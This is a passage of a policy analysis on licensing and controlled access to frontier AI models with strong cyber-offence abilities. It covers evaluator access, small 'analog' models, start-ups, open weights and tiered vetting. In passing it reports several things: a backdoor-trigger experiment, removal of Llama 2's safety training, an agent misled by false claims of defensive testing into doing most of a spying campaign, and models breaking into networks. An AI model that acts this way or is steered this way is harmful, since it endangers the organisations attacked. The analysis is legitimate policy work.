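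Rival developers quickly used the directive in their marketing. Japan's Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the Chinese company Z.ai promised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lost trust will be hard to regain, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that European and Asian customers are looking for alternatives. But these advertisements don't show that customers switched. Chinese open-weight models had been gaining users since late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, so the directive can't explain most of that growth.

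Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo even though it could use GPS, partly because the United States could deny the service in a crisis. Copying that approach for frontier AI would be much harder. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion, not counting electricity or researchers, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier models.

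As a cheaper fallback, the two authors recommend that a country run open-weight or licensed models on its own computers for government and critical services, at a cost of tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They also recommend negotiating guarantees of access to the best models and keeping copies of open weights, in case Washington restricts those too. This would keep services running during another shutdown, but the fallback models would be weaker than the best American ones, which attackers might still find a way to use.

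Companies in China and Russia have never had access. Excluding them creates security risks for everyone else too. Mosk found that the exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers link into large networks of infected devices. Attackers can use those networks against targets anywhere, so Americans would also benefit if the manufacturers found the flaws first.

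### Independent researchers

Freelance security researchers search companies' software for flaws and often earn a bounty for each one they find. They didn't get access to Mythos Preview, so they had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing members' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than a researcher with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software.

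Researchers seem to have moved their work rather than quit. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, and Mosk has no data on the researchers' earnings. The shift may have helped companies outside Glasswing, because more people were checking their code.

Researchers who check developers' safety claims can't test a model without access to it, a complaint Gizmodo made about Mythos Preview. The security company Aisle managed a partial check by using small open-source models to find flaws that Anthropic had already publicised. But a flaw is easier to find when you know it exists, so this does not show that the small models could replace Mythos.

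Even invited evaluators often get limited access and too little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can use the model but not look inside it, and they learn very little about how it was made. At the middle level, they can see some of its inner workings and get substantial information about how it was made. At the highest, they can examine it fully. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. A licensing law could set a level for each kind of test.

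Evaluators also need to know which model they are testing. The Stimson Center reports that during Fable 5's first two days on sale, requests that looked like attempts to copy the model's abilities went to the older Opus 4.8 without the user being told. A researcher whose test set off that filter could have published results for the wrong model. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law that would give outsiders something to study without giving them the frontier model. Each lab that releases a frontier model would have to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months, trained on the same data and on the large model's outputs. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (individual weights), so a trillion-parameter model would need an analog with 5 billion to 50 billion.

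An analog with 8 billion parameters would cost an estimated $92,759, including three years of hosting, if the lab reused its existing data and equipment. A lab that didn't comply could face a fine or a suspension of future releases.

For the proposal to work, safety methods developed on a small model must also work on a large one. The proposal cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a way to suppress it. They then adapted the fix to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%.

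That is encouraging, but the largest model was only six times the size of the smallest. Another experiment they cite went from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion. Under the proposed law, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. The analog would also deliberately lack the frontier model's full abilities, so nobody could use it to check whether Mythos can break into a company's network. It would be more useful for developing safety methods than for testing claims about danger.

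### Start-ups and smaller developers

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that licensing protects the leading companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for a long review much more easily than a start-up can. He doesn't doubt that Sam Altman was sincere about safety when he asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but thinks economists had little reason to be surprised by the request.

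A review that costs $5 million a year would take 1.7% of the budget of Developer B, the invented company that spends $300 million a year on AI research and development, but only about 0.15% of the budget of a company that spends $3.3 billion. Delay could cost much more. If B can't sell its only new model for 60 days, it spends about $49 million while it waits, whereas a large rival can keep selling its earlier models.

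The usual reply, that thresholds exempt small firms, is mostly right about the direct costs. Few start-ups train models with anywhere near 10^26 FLOP, and under the FRONTIER Act even B would have only the lightest duties. But a company loses its exemption when it grows past the threshold, which may be just when it starts to threaten the leaders.

Exemptions also do not help start-ups that rely on other companies' models. OpenAI does not let organisations in Daybreak build their extra access into products for outside customers. A security start-up that wants to do so has to apply to a separate partner programme. If it doesn't get in, it has to use the public version of the model to compete against firms like CrowdStrike.

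Incumbents can gain from voluntary restrictions as well as from licensing. Lyons prefers to rely on lawsuits and developers' own restraint, and cites Glasswing as a good example, but Glasswing gave some of America's largest companies a head start without any licensing law. A start-up that a developer turns away also has even less chance of appealing than one that a regulator turns away.

### Publishers and users of open-weight models

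A regulator can change the conditions on a hosted model every month. Nobody can recall published weights, so the regulator's only real decision about them is whether to allow their release, although it could later order websites to remove the file.

A licence to publish would therefore need a stricter test. Safeguards offer little protection if users can remove them, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200. The regulator would have to test the model after experts had tried to remove its safeguards and train it for harmful tasks. It could also require a period of hosted access before publication, while the developer can still switch the model off.

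AISI and CAISI had very little time to assess Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. They published their assessment on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A licensing official would have had to decide whether that one success justified keeping the weights private permanently.

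The law would also have to deal with modified copies. Public websites host millions of models, many of them altered versions of a few originals, and no regulator could test them all. It would be more practical to license the original publication and penalise people who deliberately retrain a model for use in attacks. An ordinary business that downloads a lawful copy shouldn't need its own licence, though the law might reasonably require it to secure the computer that runs the model.

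On 24 July a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open weights. It concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, but argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers' and that outsiders can inspect open models for faults. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed the letter, and OpenAI added its name later.

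Many of the signatories would profit from cheap open models, but a case from the same month supports their position. After a closed OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the company wanted to use Anthropic's Opus, another closed model, to investigate. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts that Opus's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

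American regulators would also have to decide how to treat foreign model weights. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, would treat a service run from a hostile country differently from a downloaded Chinese model running on an American company's computers. That distinction is sensible for data security, because the developer of a downloaded model doesn't receive the user's requests, but it doesn't address harm the user intends to do with the model.

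### How controlled access works

OpenAI's Daybreak programme shows the machinery in detail. Applicants may have to prove their identity, describe the defensive work they plan to do and name the account they will use. Daybreak Blue is the basic tier for verified defenders, and Daybreak Red is for more advanced security testing. These are the rules for three of the models:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
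|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so a freelance researcher who passes every check still gets the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Organisations must also turn on the extra access for specific staff or projects, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved IP addresses. These limits make a stolen password less useful.

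A statement of purpose is much weaker protection, because people can lie. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. A developer can ask for more evidence, such as proof that an applicant owns the systems it wants to test, but each extra document makes applying harder for small organisations.

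Nationality is harder still to check. Checking a passport when an account is opened confirms one person's citizenship, but not who uses the account afterwards, and a business account may serve thousands of employees. An internet address gives a rough location, not a citizenship. If the worry is theft or attack, checking an organisation's security and its control over its accounts would make more sense than excluding an engineer from an allied country because of her nationality.

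After granting access, the developer keeps logs so it can spot misuse and cut users off. A security team's logs could contain private source code and a list of unfixed flaws, which would be very useful to a thief. A foreign government may not want an American company to hold its logs at all. Developers can reduce the risk by deleting logs quickly, but then they have less evidence when they discover an attack weeks later.

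Vetting also produces errors, and most of them are rejections of honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. A check that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else would let in 10 criminals and turn away 1,998 honest applicants, or about 22 for each criminal caught. Having a person review the rejections would help many of these applicants, but someone has to pay for it, and a defender with an urgent need may not be able to wait.

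### Who picks the partners?

People fear that officials will reward their friends. The Center for American Progress imagined one party's national committee getting a model before an election while the other party's did not. It also worries about favouritism between developers. Hypothetically, a president could hold back one company's model while allowing one from a rival in which his family had invested, or officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of its release.

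Developers can also favour some organisations over others. Anthropic named its launch partners, but not the about 40 other organisations that got Mythos Preview in April or the 150 that joined in June. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it treated competing banks or software firms alike.

It would help most if an authority published its criteria for access, such as how many people must depend on an organisation and what security it needs, along with the number of places available. Equal treatment would mean offering the model to every organisation that meets the criteria, or drawing lots if there were too few places. If one political party's committee qualified, the other party's committee would too.

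Attackers might use a list of partners to choose targets. The authority could immediately publish the number of partners from each industry, and publish their names after the period of exclusive access ends.

Rejected applicants would also need written reasons and a quick appeal. If partners have a model to themselves for 30 days and an appeal takes 45, an organisation that wins its appeal gets no early access. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to override restrictions. Court review would help in a long dispute, but Congress would rarely act in time.

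### One model under three access rules

A developer hosting a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 could give everyone the same version, give verified users more access than the public, or admit only organisations it has chosen.

| Access rule | Who can use the model | What misuse remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone who signs up, with the same safeguards for all | A criminal can open an account and try to trick the safeguards |
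| Tiered | Anyone can use a filtered version; verified defenders get more of its cyber abilities | A criminal can trick the filters, lie to get verified or steal a verified account |
| Invitation only | Chosen organisations and their staff | An employee can misuse the model, or an intruder can get in through a partner or supplier |

Under general access, the developer has to choose one level of safeguards for everybody. Loose safeguards give criminals a powerful tool, but with strict ones a hospital investigating a break-in may get the same refusal that Hugging Face did.

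Invitation-only access leaves the fewest users to monitor, but unauthorized people can still get in. Someone reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor in April. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Invitation-only access also excludes nearly all small defenders, who face the same attackers as large ones.

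Tiered access is the best of the three for a hosted model if the filters work reasonably well, because an honest user who is wrongly rejected in vetting loses only some of the model's abilities. It would do more for small organisations if developers let individual researchers apply for the top tier and paid for security firms to help hospitals and utilities that can't use the model themselves. If the filters fail badly, tiered access becomes general access to a dangerous model, and the developer would need to limit access to invited users until it had fixed the filters.
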